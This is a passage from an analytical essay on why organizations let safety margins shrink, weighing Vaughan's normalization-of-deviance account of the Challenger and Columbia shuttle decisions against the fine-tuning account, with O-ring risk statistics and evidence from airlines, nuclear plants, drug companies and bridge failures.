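Dalal and colleagues used a method called logistic regression, which estimates how a probability changes with some other quantity while keeping it between 0 and 1. They treated each flight as six trials, one for each field joint. If p is the chance of heat damage to a joint's first ring and t is the temperature in degrees Fahrenheit, the model is:

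ln[p/(1 − p)] = a + bt

A logistic model of ring damage against temperature, fitted to the nine damaged rings in the Commission's table, has intercept a = 5.085 and slope b = −0.1156 per °F. The odds of damage roughly triple with every 10°F of cooling. The estimated chance of damage to a given ring is 3 percent at 75°F, 14 percent at 60°F and 82 percent at 31°F. The model therefore predicts damage in about five of the six field joints at 31°F.

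Most damaged rings had still sealed, so estimating the chance of disaster takes more steps. The National Research Council worked through one possible sequence for a single joint at 31°F:

1. Hot gas erodes the first ring: 95 percent.
2. Gas then gets past the eroded ring: 29 percent, based on 7 of 24 eroded rings in field and nozzle joints.
3. The gas erodes the second ring: 29 percent, based on two of seven cases.
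4. The eroded second ring fails: unknown, because this had never happened.

Multiplying the probabilities of the first three steps gives about 0.079. If f is the unknown probability for the fourth step, the chance of losing at least one of the six joints is 1 − (1 − 0.079f)⁶. This chance is about 11 percent if f is one in four and about 21 percent if f is one in two.

Dalal and colleagues estimated that the probability of a catastrophic field-joint failure was at least 13 percent at 31°F and would have been at least 2 percent at 60°F. The risk would have been substantial even in mild weather, as one would expect of a faulty joint.

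These estimates extrapolate far beyond the data. All the earlier launches took place at between 53 and 81°F, and the forecast was 22 degrees colder than the coldest of them. The National Research Council's 90 percent interval for the first step alone ran from 50 to 100 percent. There was also some contrary evidence, since test motors had fired at 40, 45 and 49°F without damage to their rings. These motors were fired on their sides, which Robison and colleagues note put more stress on the joints than a launch did. But engineers had packed extra putty into these motors by hand.

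The statisticians also had the benefit of hindsight, because they knew which cause to examine. An analyst in 1985 might have tried ten possible causes, including the putty, the lighter cases and the position of the joint. If none of the ten had any effect, there would still be a 40 percent chance that at least one passed the usual 1-in-20 test of significance. The chance that at least one gave a result as unlikely as 1 in 250 would be only about 4 percent. The bench test also gave a physical reason to take temperature seriously, so the case against a cold launch did not depend on the statistics alone.

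### How well the experimentation account fits

| Decision | Did it cut a margin? | Was earlier success a reason? | Was it meant to teach something? | Could people read the result? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the joint after the 1977 test | No, but it left a smaller margin than intended | Yes, the test firings | No | Only partly, because test motors had extra putty |
| Fly lighter cases, 1983 | Yes | Unclear | On the ground | On the ground, though people disagreed |
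| Waive the backup rule, 1983 | On paper | Yes | No | Only if the first ring failed |
| Raise the leak-check pressure, 1983–85 | It weakened the putty to test the rings | No, failed checks were | Yes, about how the rings were seated | Not the effect on the putty |
| Accept erosion, 1984 | It relaxed a standard | Yes | Partly | Yes, and a flight exceeded the limit |
| Launch at 31°F, 1986 | Yes, sharply | Partly | No | Only through disaster |

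Starbuck and Milliken's account best fits the waiver and the acceptance of erosion, where a record of success helped justify a weaker standard. But in both cases the hardware stayed the same and NASA changed what it would tolerate. The margin required on paper shrank in steps after successes, while the actual margin varied from flight to flight with the putty, the leak check and the weather. Nobody was tracking the actual margin.

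The account explains less about why NASA and Thiokol took so long to repair a known defect. Ray had proposed a new tang in 1977, and a design for the capture feature existed by 1982. Marshall ordered 72 steel case segments with that feature in July 1985. At the August briefing, Marshall and Thiokol expected to introduce the long-term changes in 27 months and said it was safe to keep flying until then. The shuttle flew nine times in 1985, and at that rate it would have flown about 20 more times before the repair. The chance of losing a shuttle during those flights would have been about 18 percent using the engineers' estimate of a 1 in 100 chance of disaster per flight, and 0.02 percent using the managers' estimate of 1 in 100,000.

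Success mattered here too, because each safe flight made waiting seem less risky. But the organizations were postponing a repair rather than testing a sound design to find its limit. Thiokol had a financial incentive to delay. According to *The Challenger Accident*, the company could earn up to 14 percent of its contract's value for saving money and delivering on time, but at most 1 percent for its safety record. To get extra money for the redesign, Thiokol would have had to submit a change request and so admit that its design had failed.

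*The Challenger Accident* argues that the Commission oversimplified these events, since Marshall's managers had studied the joint and sincerely concluded that it was not hazardous. If so, that counts against calling the flights deliberate experiments, because managers who believed there was little left to learn had no reason to plan a flight in order to learn from it. Their belief would still have come from earlier successes, as Starbuck and Milliken's account requires.

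The final decision is the hardest to read as an experiment. Gradual trimming of the margin might have taken launches from 53°F to 50°F and then to 47°F, with an inspection of the rings after each flight. Challenger instead launched at 31°F, 22 degrees colder than any launch before it, a jump almost as large as the whole range of previous launch temperatures. NASA did not choose the cold, but it could have waited. Dalal and colleagues estimated that waiting for 60°F would have cut the risk of catastrophic joint failure from at least 13 percent to perhaps 2 percent, so launching in the cold made sense only if avoiding the delay was worth an extra 11 percent chance of losing the shuttle and its crew. By the same estimate, the joints had up to an 87 percent chance of holding. If they had held, a rule against launching in colder weather than before would have allowed the next launch at 31°F.

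## The cultural explanation and where it disagrees

Diane Vaughan explains how managers and engineers came to believe that the booster joint was safe enough while the boosters kept returning with damaged O-rings. She began her research in 1986 by looking for a case of misconduct.

### Mistake, not misconduct

Vaughan expected to confirm what sociologists call the "amoral calculator" model. As she describes it in *Rational Choice, Situated Action, and the Social Control of Organizations* (1998), managers under competitive pressure compare the gain from breaking a rule with the likely penalty, and break it if the gain is larger. A well-known example is the Ford Pinto. In an internal memo, Ford compared the cost of redesigning the car with the cost of the expected accidents, valuing a human life at $200,000. The redesign would have cost more, and Ford went ahead with the flawed car.

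If the model fit Challenger, NASA's managers would have known the launch was dangerous, broken the rules on reporting safety concerns, and launched because the agency needed to keep its schedule. This is the "rational choice" that Vaughan attacks. In rational experimentation, by contrast, people take a risk partly to learn how large it is. People at NASA could therefore have been experimenting even if none of them was an amoral calculator.

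Vaughan (2004), in *Theorizing disaster*, recounts how the evidence changed her mind. The Presidential Commission had deposited more than 122,000 pages of NASA documents at the National Archives, along with transcripts of 160 interviews by government investigators. Nearly 60 percent of the interviewees had never testified before the Commission. Vaughan studied in depth the three most controversial rule violations that the Commission had reported. In the thirteenth month of her project, she found that all three actions had followed NASA's rules.

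The waivers show how this could happen. Commission members asked why Lawrence Mulloy, the booster manager at Marshall, had "waived" a launch constraint before flight after flight, as if he had ignored it. At NASA, a waiver was a signed document that allowed an exception after an extra engineering review. According to Vaughan, the constraint was meant to ensure this review took place, and did not by itself stop flights.

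Vaughan also found a 1981 NASA document called "The Acceptable Risk Process." It required engineers to decide before each launch whether they could accept the risk that would remain after every precaution. Feynman had been astonished to find the words "acceptable risk" in the booster charts, but they also appeared in the charts for other parts of the shuttle. She concluded that the disaster resulted from "mistake, not misconduct."

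A signed waiver is evidence that Mulloy followed a procedure, but the review behind it could still have been poor. The standard wording is also a problem for Vaughan, because if engineers had to call a risk acceptable before a shuttle could fly, the phrase on their charts is only weak evidence that they believed it.

One of Vaughan's corrections to the Commission also goes too far. She writes that its report had the Marshall engineer Leon Ray calling the joint design "unacceptable" in 1977, when he had said it was unacceptable to leave the design unchanged. But the report quoted him correctly in its chapter on the joint's history. It also quoted a 1979 memo, written by Ray and signed by his superior, that called Thiokol's position on the joint "completely unacceptable." Ray's objections were strong when he made them. They may have faded because, as Vaughan adds, he later joined a team that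 made the changes he had proposed.

### Three factors

Vaughan attributes the acceptance of O-ring damage to three factors acting together. She calls one of them the production of culture. The managers and engineers who worked on the boosters developed a shared belief that the joint was an acceptable risk, and they renewed it through a sequence of five steps:

1. Inspectors find damage after a flight, which is a possible sign of danger.
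2. The group officially acknowledges the danger.
3. Engineers analyze the damage and often fix what they think caused it.
4. The group officially accepts the remaining risk.
5. The shuttle flies and returns safely, and the decision becomes a precedent.

The pattern of damage did not shake this belief. Several flights without damage often followed a flight with it, which suggested that the latest fix had worked. Some damage seemed to have a cause that was unlikely to recur, such as the record cold of January 1985. Once damage became frequent, people took it as a sign that the joint was behaving as predicted.

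Vaughan uses "culture of production" to mean the wider expectations that made continuing to fly seem normal. NASA had inherited a demand for rigorous, quantitative engineering from the Apollo program. In the 1970s it sold the shuttle to Congress as a "space bus" that would largely pay for itself, so cost and schedule became measures of success too. Heavier use of contractors then added many new rules and a lot of paperwork.

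These demands influenced what people worried about. A manager on the booster project told Vaughan that he had spent far more time each day on the parachutes than on the O-rings. If a parachute failed, a reusable booster sank, whereas eroded O-rings "didn't have serious economic consequences." Stopping flights for a long series of tests would have required strong numerical evidence of danger, and the group had none. Following every procedure also reassured the group's members that they had been careful. The Commission's chairman, William Rogers, noticed a similar problem during the hearings. According to the Los Angeles Times' *NASA Procedures Flawed, Panel Says*, he described a tangled process that served to "eliminate the elements of judgment and good sense."

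Structural secrecy explains why nobody outside the group stepped in. Vaughan uses the term for how an organization's structure can keep people from understanding a problem even when nobody is hiding it. At the lowest level of each preflight review, engineers argued for a day over thick packages of charts. By the top level, the booster presentation had shrunk to two pages and ten minutes, and it left out the doubts and contradictory data. Senior reviewers questioned what the group presented but relied on the same group for the underlying analysis. Outside safety panels visited infrequently and heard mainly about problems NASA's engineers already considered serious.

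Vaughan found that all three factors again affected decisions on the evening before the Challenger launch, when thirty-four people in Utah, Alabama and Florida discussed the cold by telephone. Thiokol's engineers had set themselves a deadline so that NASA could decide before expensive launch preparations began at midnight. They divided up the charts and faxed them without first checking them together, and NASA's managers found errors. Thiokol's staff then left the line to talk privately. The engineers did not know that people at the other two sites expected the launch to be stopped. When Thiokol's managers returned with a recommendation to fly, the other sites did not know that the engineers still objected. Vaughan reports that all but one of those engineers expected further damage to the boosters, not a catastrophe.

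### What each account predicts

Vaughan writes that "each and every launch recommendation was a rational choice," because people's situation limited the options they could see. Starbuck and Milliken, who describe organizations trimming their safety margins as successes accumulate, also regard each step as sensible. The two accounts differ over what led to these steps. Neither was written as a set of predictions, but each suggests what one should find at NASA.

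| Question | If fine-tuning explains the decisions | If normalization explains them |
|---|---|---|
| Did people know they were experimenting? | At least partly, so they should treat flights as evidence about the limit | No, so they should treat damage as routine |
| Did the standard of comparison move unnoticed? | People grow used to damage, so newcomers should notice it | Each decision sets a precedent, so newcomers should accept it |
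| Where did preferences come from? | From different jobs, so engineers should resist cuts that managers want | From shared training and surroundings, so both should agree |
| What would have stopped them? | A better estimate of the risk, or a disaster | Independent outsiders, or different goals and budgets |

People at NASA knew in general that they were experimenting. The 1981 document described the shuttle as experimental, and engineers expected to learn from each flight. But they did not apply this attitude consistently to the joint. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident found that Thiokol's management and Marshall's project managers believed there was ample margin to fly with erosion, as long as workers checked the joints for leaks at the higher pressure. People with that belief would see the next flight as routine, as Vaughan's account predicts.

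Roger Boisjoly, Thiokol's leading expert on the seals, is a partial exception. Bench tests had shown that an O-ring could keep contact with the metal during the first 170 milliseconds of ignition. "That was my comfort basis of continuing to fly under normal circumstances," he told the Commission, and by "normal" he meant conditions within the existing data. He knew the limits of that data and did not want to go beyond them. That is much closer to how a careful experimenter thinks, although he was willing to repeat conditions that had already caused damage.

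The standard of comparison moved from no O-ring damage to a growing amount. But people noticed each change, since they analyzed it, presented it to superiors and signed off on it. They were much less likely to notice the total change, because a reviewer could approve the latest damage by comparing it with damage that an earlier review had approved. Comparing every new case with the original standard would have exposed the drift, but it would not have settled whether to fly, since original standards sometimes prove too strict.

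Newcomers help separate the two explanations. If acclimatization happened only in individual minds, someone who had just joined the program should have found burned O-rings alarming. But Vaughan was struck that the same decisions recurred even as the people making them changed. New members apparently inherited the precedents along with the reasons for them. A defender of Starbuck and Milliken could reasonably answer that organizations store past lessons in their routines, as Levitt and March argued, but would then be accepting most of Vaughan's point.

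The evidence is mixed on whether engineers and managers had different preferences. Ray's objections in the late 1970s and the argument on the evening before the launch fit Starbuck and Milliken's picture of engineers defending a margin against managers. But Vaughan found that the two groups agreed in the years between. The engineers who opposed the Challenger launch had prepared the charts and risk assessments that supported earlier flights. She traces this agreement to the engineering profession, which trains people to expect tight budgets, deadlines and compromise. Many of the managers had also trained as engineers.

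Accounts still differ on how far the engineers agreed. Vaughan writes that Boisjoly considered the boosters an acceptable risk until the evening before the launch. Robison and colleagues, including Boisjoly himself, write that the engineers had already argued for grounding the shuttle and lost. Boisjoly's testimony about his "comfort basis" supports Vaughan, but he may have found reasons to accept the decision to keep flying after arguing against it.

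The two accounts are close on what would have stopped the launch. Vaughan writes that a chart of temperature and damage for all previous flights would have met NASA's demand for quantitative proof and stopped the launch. If she is right, the group could still recognize risk and would have responded to a better analysis of data it already had. Better analysis is also the remedy one would propose for a badly run experiment. Her explanation is still needed to understand why nobody drew the chart. People were short of time in an unfamiliar situation, so they fell back on their usual procedures, which required anyone who wanted to change the accepted view to supply the numbers.

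NASA could also stop flying when it recognized a danger. It halted flights over a cracked fuel duct in a main engine, and the booster engineers who opposed the Challenger launch had earlier caused a two-month delay. So production pressure did not override every safety concern, and it mattered most for ambiguous problems that the shuttle had so far survived.

Vaughan's remedies aim to change the conditions in which people make decisions. She suggests frequent visits by regulators, who might notice what insiders take for granted, and goals that match the available money. She accepts that people should answer for the harm they cause, but expects punishment alone to achieve little, because the next person in the job will face the same pressures. The Columbia accident, seventeen years after Challenger, gave some indication of whether she was right.

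### Columbia

On February 1, 2003, the space shuttle Columbia broke apart on its return to Earth, and all seven people aboard died. A piece of insulating foam from the external fuel tank had struck the left wing 81.9 seconds into the flight. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) examined why NASA had kept flying with a known foam problem and found that the decisions closely resembled NASA's decisions about the O-rings.

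The shuttle's designers had not expected foam debris to cause trouble, but foam may have come off on every flight. One section, the left bipod ramp, had lost foam on about 10 percent of the flights for which there was visible evidence. NASA treated each safe return as evidence that the shuttle could tolerate the damage. It called a problem "in-family" if it fell within past experience, which the Board compared to an elastic waistband that stretched to hold larger and larger departures from the design.

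In October 2002, a large piece of bipod foam damaged part of a booster. Managers gave it a lower classification than earlier losses of bipod foam and postponed the deadline for fixing the problem until after Columbia's flight.

The earlier safe returns were weak evidence about the next strike. If bipod foam came off on 10 percent of the 112 flights before Columbia's last, it came off on about 11 flights. By the upper-bound method, after 11 such losses without a disaster, it is still reasonably plausible that as many as 24 percent of such losses would destroy a shuttle. That figure does not account for the pieces of foam getting bigger.

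After the strike, engineers asked for images of the wing. Managers told them to demonstrate a "mandatory need" for the images without explaining how, even though the engineers needed the images to find out whether there was a danger. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board observed that in both accidents engineers had to prove that the shuttle was unsafe, when the normal requirement was to prove that it was safe. NASA also relied on a computer model of debris damage for an impact 400 times outside the model's validated limits.

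The Board concluded that NASA had never fixed the organizational failures behind Challenger. It gave these failures as much weight as the physical cause of the accident, but insisted that individuals remained accountable for their actions.

Supporters of the fine-tuning account can point to the 87 missions that NASA flew between the two accidents without losing a shuttle. Confidence returned, and budget pressure led NASA to cut its safety staff and hand more of their work to contractors. The Board cited Starbuck and Milliken's article when it described how NASA made small corrections and lived with its problems until it was too late. On this reading, NASA learned from Challenger how much cold an O-ring could stand but nothing about how hard a blow a wing could take, so it could start trimming safety margins again elsewhere. This limits Starbuck and Milliken's suggestion that disasters may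 halt fine-tuning, because Challenger ended flights with the old joint without permanently ending the wider process.

Vaughan draws a different lesson in *System Effects*, which is that replacing individuals is not enough. After Challenger, NASA transferred or retired the managers responsible, improved its records of recurring problems and gave astronauts a part in the decision to launch. But its safety offices still got their money from the activities they were supposed to oversee, and tight budgets and ambitious schedules returned. Different people in similar circumstances then made similar decisions. This fits her claim, though we can't know what would have happened if the old managers had stayed.

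NASA's first acceptance of foam damage also supports Vaughan's explanation. NASA had expected launch and reentry to damage the shuttle's heat-resistant tiles, and had budgeted for replacing them. When foam damaged tiles on the very first flight, in 1981, NASA therefore classed the damage as a maintenance problem. Earlier successes cannot explain that decision, because there had been no earlier flights, although later successes probably made it harder to reverse. Vaughan also notes that engineers left no series of worried memos about foam like those about the O-rings. If nobody was worried, it is hard to argue that people were knowingly testing a limit.

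Columbia was not an independent test of Vaughan's theory, however, because she worked on the Board's staff and wrote the chapter comparing the two accidents. Her 1996 book had predicted another accident, but one was fairly likely whatever NASA's culture was like. At the engineers' estimate of 1 in 100 per flight, any 50 flights carried about a 40 percent chance of losing a shuttle. The similar history of decisions is better evidence, but one part of her account fits it less well. The Board found that managers relied on an informal chain of command outside the organization's rules during Columbia's flight, whereas Vaughan's explanation of Challenger emphasizes how faithfully people followed the rules.

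Columbia also casts doubt on the simple remedy of including safety representatives in meetings. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident wrote that "no one thought to invite a safety representative" to the telephone meeting before the Challenger launch. Safety representatives did attend the meetings about Columbia's foam strike, but they listened and agreed with everyone else.

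### Did managers override known warnings?

Many people who worked on the boosters or investigated the accident hold a harsher view than either Vaughan or Starbuck and Milliken. According to *Power to Explore*, a history of the Marshall Space Flight Center, the Commission believed that the responsible managers at Thiokol and Marshall knew or should have known that the joints were dangerous. They had neither told senior shuttle officials nor acted promptly to reduce the risk. The Los Angeles Times (1986) reported that the Commission singled out Marshall and Mulloy for harsh criticism.

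The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident found that the senior officials responsible for the launch did not know about the launch constraint on the boosters or the six consecutive waivers before the Challenger flight. The day before the launch, Judson Lovingood, a deputy manager at Marshall, advised his superior, Stanley Reinartz, to alert the head of the shuttle program to a possible delay. Reinartz confirmed to the Commission that he himself had decided not to take the matter higher.

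In a 2009 memoir, Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site, described the commercial pressure on his company. *O-rings and production pressure*, an essay on the memoir, reports that NASA had delayed signing a large contract with Thiokol and was considering a second supplier. The delay and a second supplier together could have cost Thiokol more than a billion dollars.

When Thiokol recommended against launching, a Marshall official said he was "appalled." Mulloy asked, "My God, Thiokol, when do you want me to launch, next April?" In the private discussion that followed, Thiokol's engineers still advised against launching. Jerry Mason, a senior executive, then told the vice president for engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. McDonald refused to sign the recommendation to launch, so his boss signed it. The essay concludes that executives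 at NASA and Thiokol put production and business interests ahead of safety.

Vaughan found that the managers followed the rules, and she also objects that the Commission heard a lopsided selection of witnesses. Of the 15 working engineers who took part in the telephone meeting, it called the seven who had opposed the launch and none of those who had favored it. The Commission had only three months and often searched the documents by keyword, so its members read statements without the surrounding decisions. In her 1996 book, quoted in the essay, Vaughan also points out that even NASA's most outspoken critics, including McDonald and Boisjoly, had not accused anyone of knowingly breaking safety rules and risking lives to meet the schedule.

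A simple calculation supports Vaughan on one point. If a manager cared only about money and schedule, and losing a shuttle would cost a thousand times as much as a delay, he should launch only if the cold added less than 1 in 1,000 to the chance of disaster. An amoral calculator who reasoned correctly would therefore have waited, unless he greatly underestimated the danger. So even the harshest account of the managers' motives must explain why their estimate was so low, as Vaughan does.

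Her reply is weaker against the milder charge that commercial pressure made managers demand more evidence for a delay than for a launch. People can do that while following every rule. Thiokol's executives overruled the engineers who knew the joint best, soon after their main customer had objected to the engineers' advice. Vaughan's culture of production includes pressure of this kind, but she thinks it influenced people before they made any conscious choice. Mason's remark about hats suggests that at least one executive knew he was setting aside engineering judgment.

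Boisjoly had a similar complaint. When Vaughan sent her draft to the people she had interviewed, most offered small factual corrections, but he told her, "You make us sound like puppets." The others' acceptance supports her account less than it might seem to, because the account cleared several of them of misconduct. Boisjoly's objection also points to a gap in the theory, because even if a shared culture explains why people went along with the launch, something else has to explain why McDonald would not sign.

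### Disagreements of fact and of description

Some of these disputes are factual, and the documents can settle a few of them. Vaughan has the better evidence on whether managers broke NASA's rules, at least for the three actions she studied most closely. But the Commission has the better case on what senior officials knew. Vaughan writes that everyone at the agency knew about the O-ring problem and its history, and Mulloy said much the same in his testimony. The Commission, however, found no mention of the problem in several inches of paper from the reviews for Challenger's last flight. Senior officials may have known that O-rings had eroded without knowing that Marshall had formally classed the erosion as a reason not to fly.

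There is also a factual dispute about how organizations start accepting damage. If they do so because of a run of successes, they should be wary of the first signs of damage and relax later. But NASA accepted foam damage after the first shuttle flight, and it did not report the first O-ring erosion, from the second flight, at the top-level review for the third. Success helps explain why NASA kept accepting damage and came to accept worse damage, but something else started it in these two cases.

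Whether to call the flights "experiments" depends mostly on what one is describing. An outsider can use the word for any flight that might reveal something about the joint, even if the people involved considered it routine. Starbuck and Milliken describe what people could have learned from the flights, while Vaughan is concerned with what they thought they were doing at the time.

The two explanations also use the word "rational" differently. For Vaughan, a decision is rational if it made sense to the people making it, given their situation. Almost any sincere decision would meet that standard. Rational experimentation also requires people to weigh the possible gain and the possible loss against what they expect to learn. Vaughan's evidence that the launch decisions made sense to the people involved does not show that they weighed them this way.

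A similar ambiguity explains part of the argument over blame. Vaughan's evidence that managers sincerely believed the joint was safe to fly counters the charge that they knew it was dangerous, but not the charge that they should have known. That second charge depends on how hard people in their position ought to look for bad news. Documents can show what the managers looked at, but readers who agree about that may still disagree about whether it was enough.

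The most important practical disagreement is over whether a moving standard causes margins to shrink or merely accompanies the shrinking. An organization could test this by requiring every review to state the total departure from the original standard. If margins then stopped shrinking, that would support Vaughan. If people still cut margins further after every success, Starbuck and Milliken's account of learning and conflicting goals would explain more.

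## Evidence from other organizations

Challenger and Columbia were both NASA accidents, and everyone who explains them knows how they ended. To test the experimentation argument more widely, we need to look at other organizations and ask whether success leads people to cut safety margins and whether those cuts lead to disaster. Hardly any study has measured a safety margin directly, so most of the evidence concerns something related, such as business strategy, maintenance spending or equipment faults.

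### What people do after success

Research on business strategy supports Levitt and March's view that success discourages change. In *The Paradox of Success*, Audia, Locke and Smith (2000) studied 25 American airlines and 125 trucking companies in the five years before and after the government deregulated each industry. They measured success by a company's return on sales compared with its industry's. They also looked at seven features of its business, such as marketing cost per mile for airlines or average haul length for truckers, and measured persistence by how little these varied after deregulation.

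The companies that had been more successful changed less. With company size and some other differences held constant, an airline one standard deviation higher in past success was 0.83 standard deviations higher in persistence, compared with 0.24 for a trucking company. Companies that persisted tended to do worse afterward, though in trucking this link was weak enough that it could easily have been chance. The decline could also have occurred because companies that do unusually well for five years often fall back toward the average whatever they do. Audia and colleagues did not control for earlier success when they linked persistence to decline.

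They also ran an experiment in which 168 students each managed a simulated cellphone company for 13 rounds. Some students did better because they got better advice at the start. After the eighth round, the simulated government deregulated the market. The more successful students again stuck to their strategies, and their results suffered. They were more satisfied and confident than the others and sought less information from critics.

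In this game, a student who "persisted" kept raising spending on advertising and sales staff at the old rate. By the same definition, an organization that trims its safety margin a little every year would be persisting if it trimmed again, so these results fit organizational fine-tuning better than they first appear to. But nobody in the study had a safety margin to cut, and a bad decision could at worst lose money or customers.

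In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) studied near misses, events in which luck helped to prevent a failure. In one experiment, students and NASA employees and contractors rated a project manager whose decisions had led to a success, a near miss or a failure. They rated the manager about as highly after a near miss as after a success, but much lower after a failure.

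In further experiments, people decided how much risk to take in a simulated operation that could damage a vehicle's wheels. In one, everyone saw the same failure data, but some also read a paragraph about near misses. People with near-miss information chose the riskier option more often. They felt safer, although they had not necessarily lowered their estimate of the probability of failure. That looks more like acclimatization than learning from evidence, since learning that the danger was smaller would have lowered their estimate.

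*Construal level theory and risky decision making following near-miss events* (Kirshner, 2021) attributes such choices to people focusing on the details of the case in front of them and neglecting base rates, or how often an outcome occurs in similar cases. These experiments are good evidence that a near miss can encourage an individual to take a risk, but weaker evidence about organizations, where colleagues can object and a series of decisions may take years.

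### Drift that nobody decides on

The Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen described how a safety margin can shrink even if nobody draws conclusions from success. In *Risk Management in a Dynamic Society* (1997), he pictured an organization's work as moving within three boundaries. Crossing the first bankrupts the organization, crossing the second gives people more work than they can manage, and crossing the third leads to accidents. Managers steer away from bankruptcy by cutting costs, and workers steer away from overload by finding easier ways to do their jobs. Both adjustments tend to push the work toward the accident boundary.

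Rasmussen compared people's small variations in how they work to the random motion of gas molecules. The cost and workload pressures give this motion a direction. Suppose a plant's staff make one small change a week, and 55 percent of the changes use up one unit of the safety margin while 45 percent restore one. The margin would stay the same or grow in about 60 percent of four-week periods. But after ten years it would be 52 units smaller on average, even though no one had decided to reduce it.

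Unlike a deliberate experimenter, who chooses a step and watches for the result, the many people in Rasmussen's model make separate adjustments for local reasons and may not know that they are affecting safety. Backup protections make the effect harder to see, because a worker who skips one check notices no harm as long as the other checks work, even though other workers may be skipping those. Success matters in this model mainly because it sets off no alarm. The model therefore implies that drift should speed up when budgets tighten, even after a bad year, while Starbuck and Milliken's argument implies that it should speed up after a run of successes.

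Rasmussen thought that adding more margin would not work for long, because cost and workload pressures would use it up. He wanted people to be able to see where the boundary was and learn to cope near it.

A study of American nuclear plants supports Rasmussen's account of where drift begins. *On the Edge* (Marcus and Nichols, 1999) draws on an analysis of 74 plants between 1980 and 1985. When a utility had a low return on its assets in one period, its plants tended to have more "significant events" in the next. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission used this term for problems such as unexpected plant behavior, deterioration of important safety equipment and unplanned releases of radioactivity. Marcus and Nichols warn that the analysis used many variables for so few plants.

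They then interviewed 24 members of the management teams at two plants, which they gave pseudonyms. Medallion Juncture had one of the best safety records in the country. Its staff had examined every major component every five years and looked for faults before they became serious. When the utility told the plant to compete on cost, managers began working back from a fixed budget and had to cut spending by as much as 4 percent. Engineers had more to do and were unsure that they could stay as watchful as before. The regulator, which had previously had few complaints, sent in a special team to investigate staff errors.

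Peninsula Haven already had a poor reputation. It responded to similar pressure by cutting the number of senior reactor operators and the time they spent on refresher training. During one shutdown, an operator made a mistake that earlier studies had identified as possible, and equipment in a reactor was severely damaged. Key backup systems also failed.

At both plants, the trouble followed budget cuts rather than a run of successes, and neither had a catastrophe. Warnings also led plants to spend more. Between 1985 and 1989, plants on the regulator's list of the worst safety risks raised their average spending on operations and maintenance by 77 percent, compared with 36 percent at other plants. The number of significant events in the industry fell from 1985 to 1988. An organization can therefore let its safety margin shrink and then widen it again, at least when a regulator is pushing it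 to.

The case studies have weaknesses that Marcus and Nichols acknowledge. They chose plants at the extremes of the industry and relied on people's own accounts. The equipment and staff were aging while the budgets shrank, so it is hard to tell how much of the decline the budget cuts caused. Nobody knew where the limit was, so the claim that plants moved "closer to the edge" is inferred from warning signs.

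### What failure teaches

*Failing to Learn?* (Madsen and Desai, 2010) tested whether organizations become more cautious after failure than after success, using rocket launches, where the two are easy to tell apart. According to strategy+business' *Making the Most of Failure*, the study covered more than 4,600 launches by organizations in nine countries between 1957 and 2004, of which 426 failed. Organizations that had experienced failures were less likely to fail later, and success brought no similar improvement. The study estimated that after a year, organizations kept 89 percent of what they had learned from failures and only 34 percent of what they had learned from successes. If those rates stayed constant, after five years they would keep 56 percent of what they learned from failures and less than 1 percent from successes.

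But the usual statistical method for such studies has a serious flaw. Researchers count an organization's past successes and failures before each attempt and estimate how both totals affect the outcome. *The Empirics of Learning from Failure* (Bennett and Snyder, 2017) tests this method on simulated records of 1,000 attempts, each with the same 1 percent chance of failure. The records contained no learning because the chance of failure never changed, yet the method found a false effect more than 99 percent of the time.

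Part of the reason is that between one failure and the next, the total of past failures stays constant while the total of past successes rises. Each failure therefore comes when the success total is at its highest for that stretch. Under this method, that pattern counts as evidence that past successes make failure more likely and past failures make it less likely, so even a record produced by rolling dice can appear to show both complacency and learning.

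Bennett and Snyder devised a method without this flaw and applied it to about 111,000 American liver transplants. They found no direct evidence that hospitals learned from failure. After a patient died within a day of surgery, the next patient at the same hospital was, if anything, slightly more likely to die within a day too. They list Madsen and Desai's study among those that used a method similar to the flawed one, but say their own results do not necessarily refute such studies, because differences in how researchers transform the data may reduce the problem. Madsen and Desai's allowance for forgetting might be one such difference. *Driven to Distraction*, a more recent study, describes the evidence on learning from failure as inconclusive and even conflicting.

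*Organizational Oscillation Between Learning and Forgetting* (Haunschild, Polidoro and Chandler, 2015) examines whether caution lasts. It uses the two shuttle accidents to develop a theory that organizations swing between safety and other goals, then tests the theory on drug companies that introduced approved drugs in the United States from 1997 to 2004. According to UT Austin News' *On Anniversary of Challenger Explosion, Study Examines Why Organizations Repeat Big Mistakes*, 48 of the 146 companies had a serious error in that period. An error counted as serious if the company had to withdraw a drug for safety reasons, add a prominent new warning to its label, or accept the regulator's refusal to approve it.

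After an error, companies applied for fewer patents, did more drug testing and published more articles on new clinical trials. The researchers interpreted this as a shift in attention from innovation to safety. The effect faded over time, which matches NASA's history between its two accidents. The study adds staff turnover, reorganization, investors and new executives to complacency as reasons for the change.

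But the results could have another explanation. A company whose drug the regulator has just rejected may have to run more trials to get it approved, and it will stop when they are finished. Testing would then rise and fall even if the company's concern for safety never changed. The study also followed companies for only eight years, which is a short time for observing repeated swings.

### Do bridges fail every thirty years?

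In *Structural Accidents and Their Causes* (1977), the engineers Paul Sibly and Alastair Walker examined four famous bridge failures: the Dee bridge in England in 1847, the Tay bridge in Scotland in 1879, the Quebec bridge in 1907 and the Tacoma Narrows bridge in Washington State in 1940. They argued that in each case, a factor that had mattered little in early bridges of the same type became critical as designers extended the design.

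The Tacoma Narrows bridge shows how safety margins can shrink after earlier successes. Early suspension bridges needed heavy or stiff roadways to cope with wind. As spans grew, engineers found that the weight of a long bridge helped steady it, and they made roadways lighter and slimmer. The Tacoma Narrows bridge had a main span of 2,800 feet but was only 39 feet wide. Its designers had allowed for the steady push of the wind, but not for the possibility that wind could make such a flexible roadway twist. The bridge collapsed four months after opening, in a wind of about 40 miles an hour.

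Petroski later extended the list to 1970, when steel box-girder bridges collapsed at Milford Haven in Wales and in Melbourne. The gaps between failures were now 32, 28, 33 and 30 years. Sibly and Walker had suggested that the interval might be about the time one generation of engineers takes to replace another, so that people who knew a design's early difficulties were no longer there to warn of them. Petroski pointed out that the next failure would be due around 2000, and thought it might involve cable-stayed bridges, whose cables run directly from towers to the roadway.

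The regularity is striking if one accepts the list, but nobody fixed the list before looking at the dates. It leaves out the suspension bridge at Angers in France, which killed more than 200 people in 1850, the Ashtabula railroad bridge in Ohio, which killed about 90 in 1876, and the Silver Bridge in West Virginia, which killed 46 in 1967. For the listed dates, the chance that no gap would be shorter than 28 years is (11/123)³, or about 1 in 1,400, if the three middle dates had fallen at random between 1847 and 1970.

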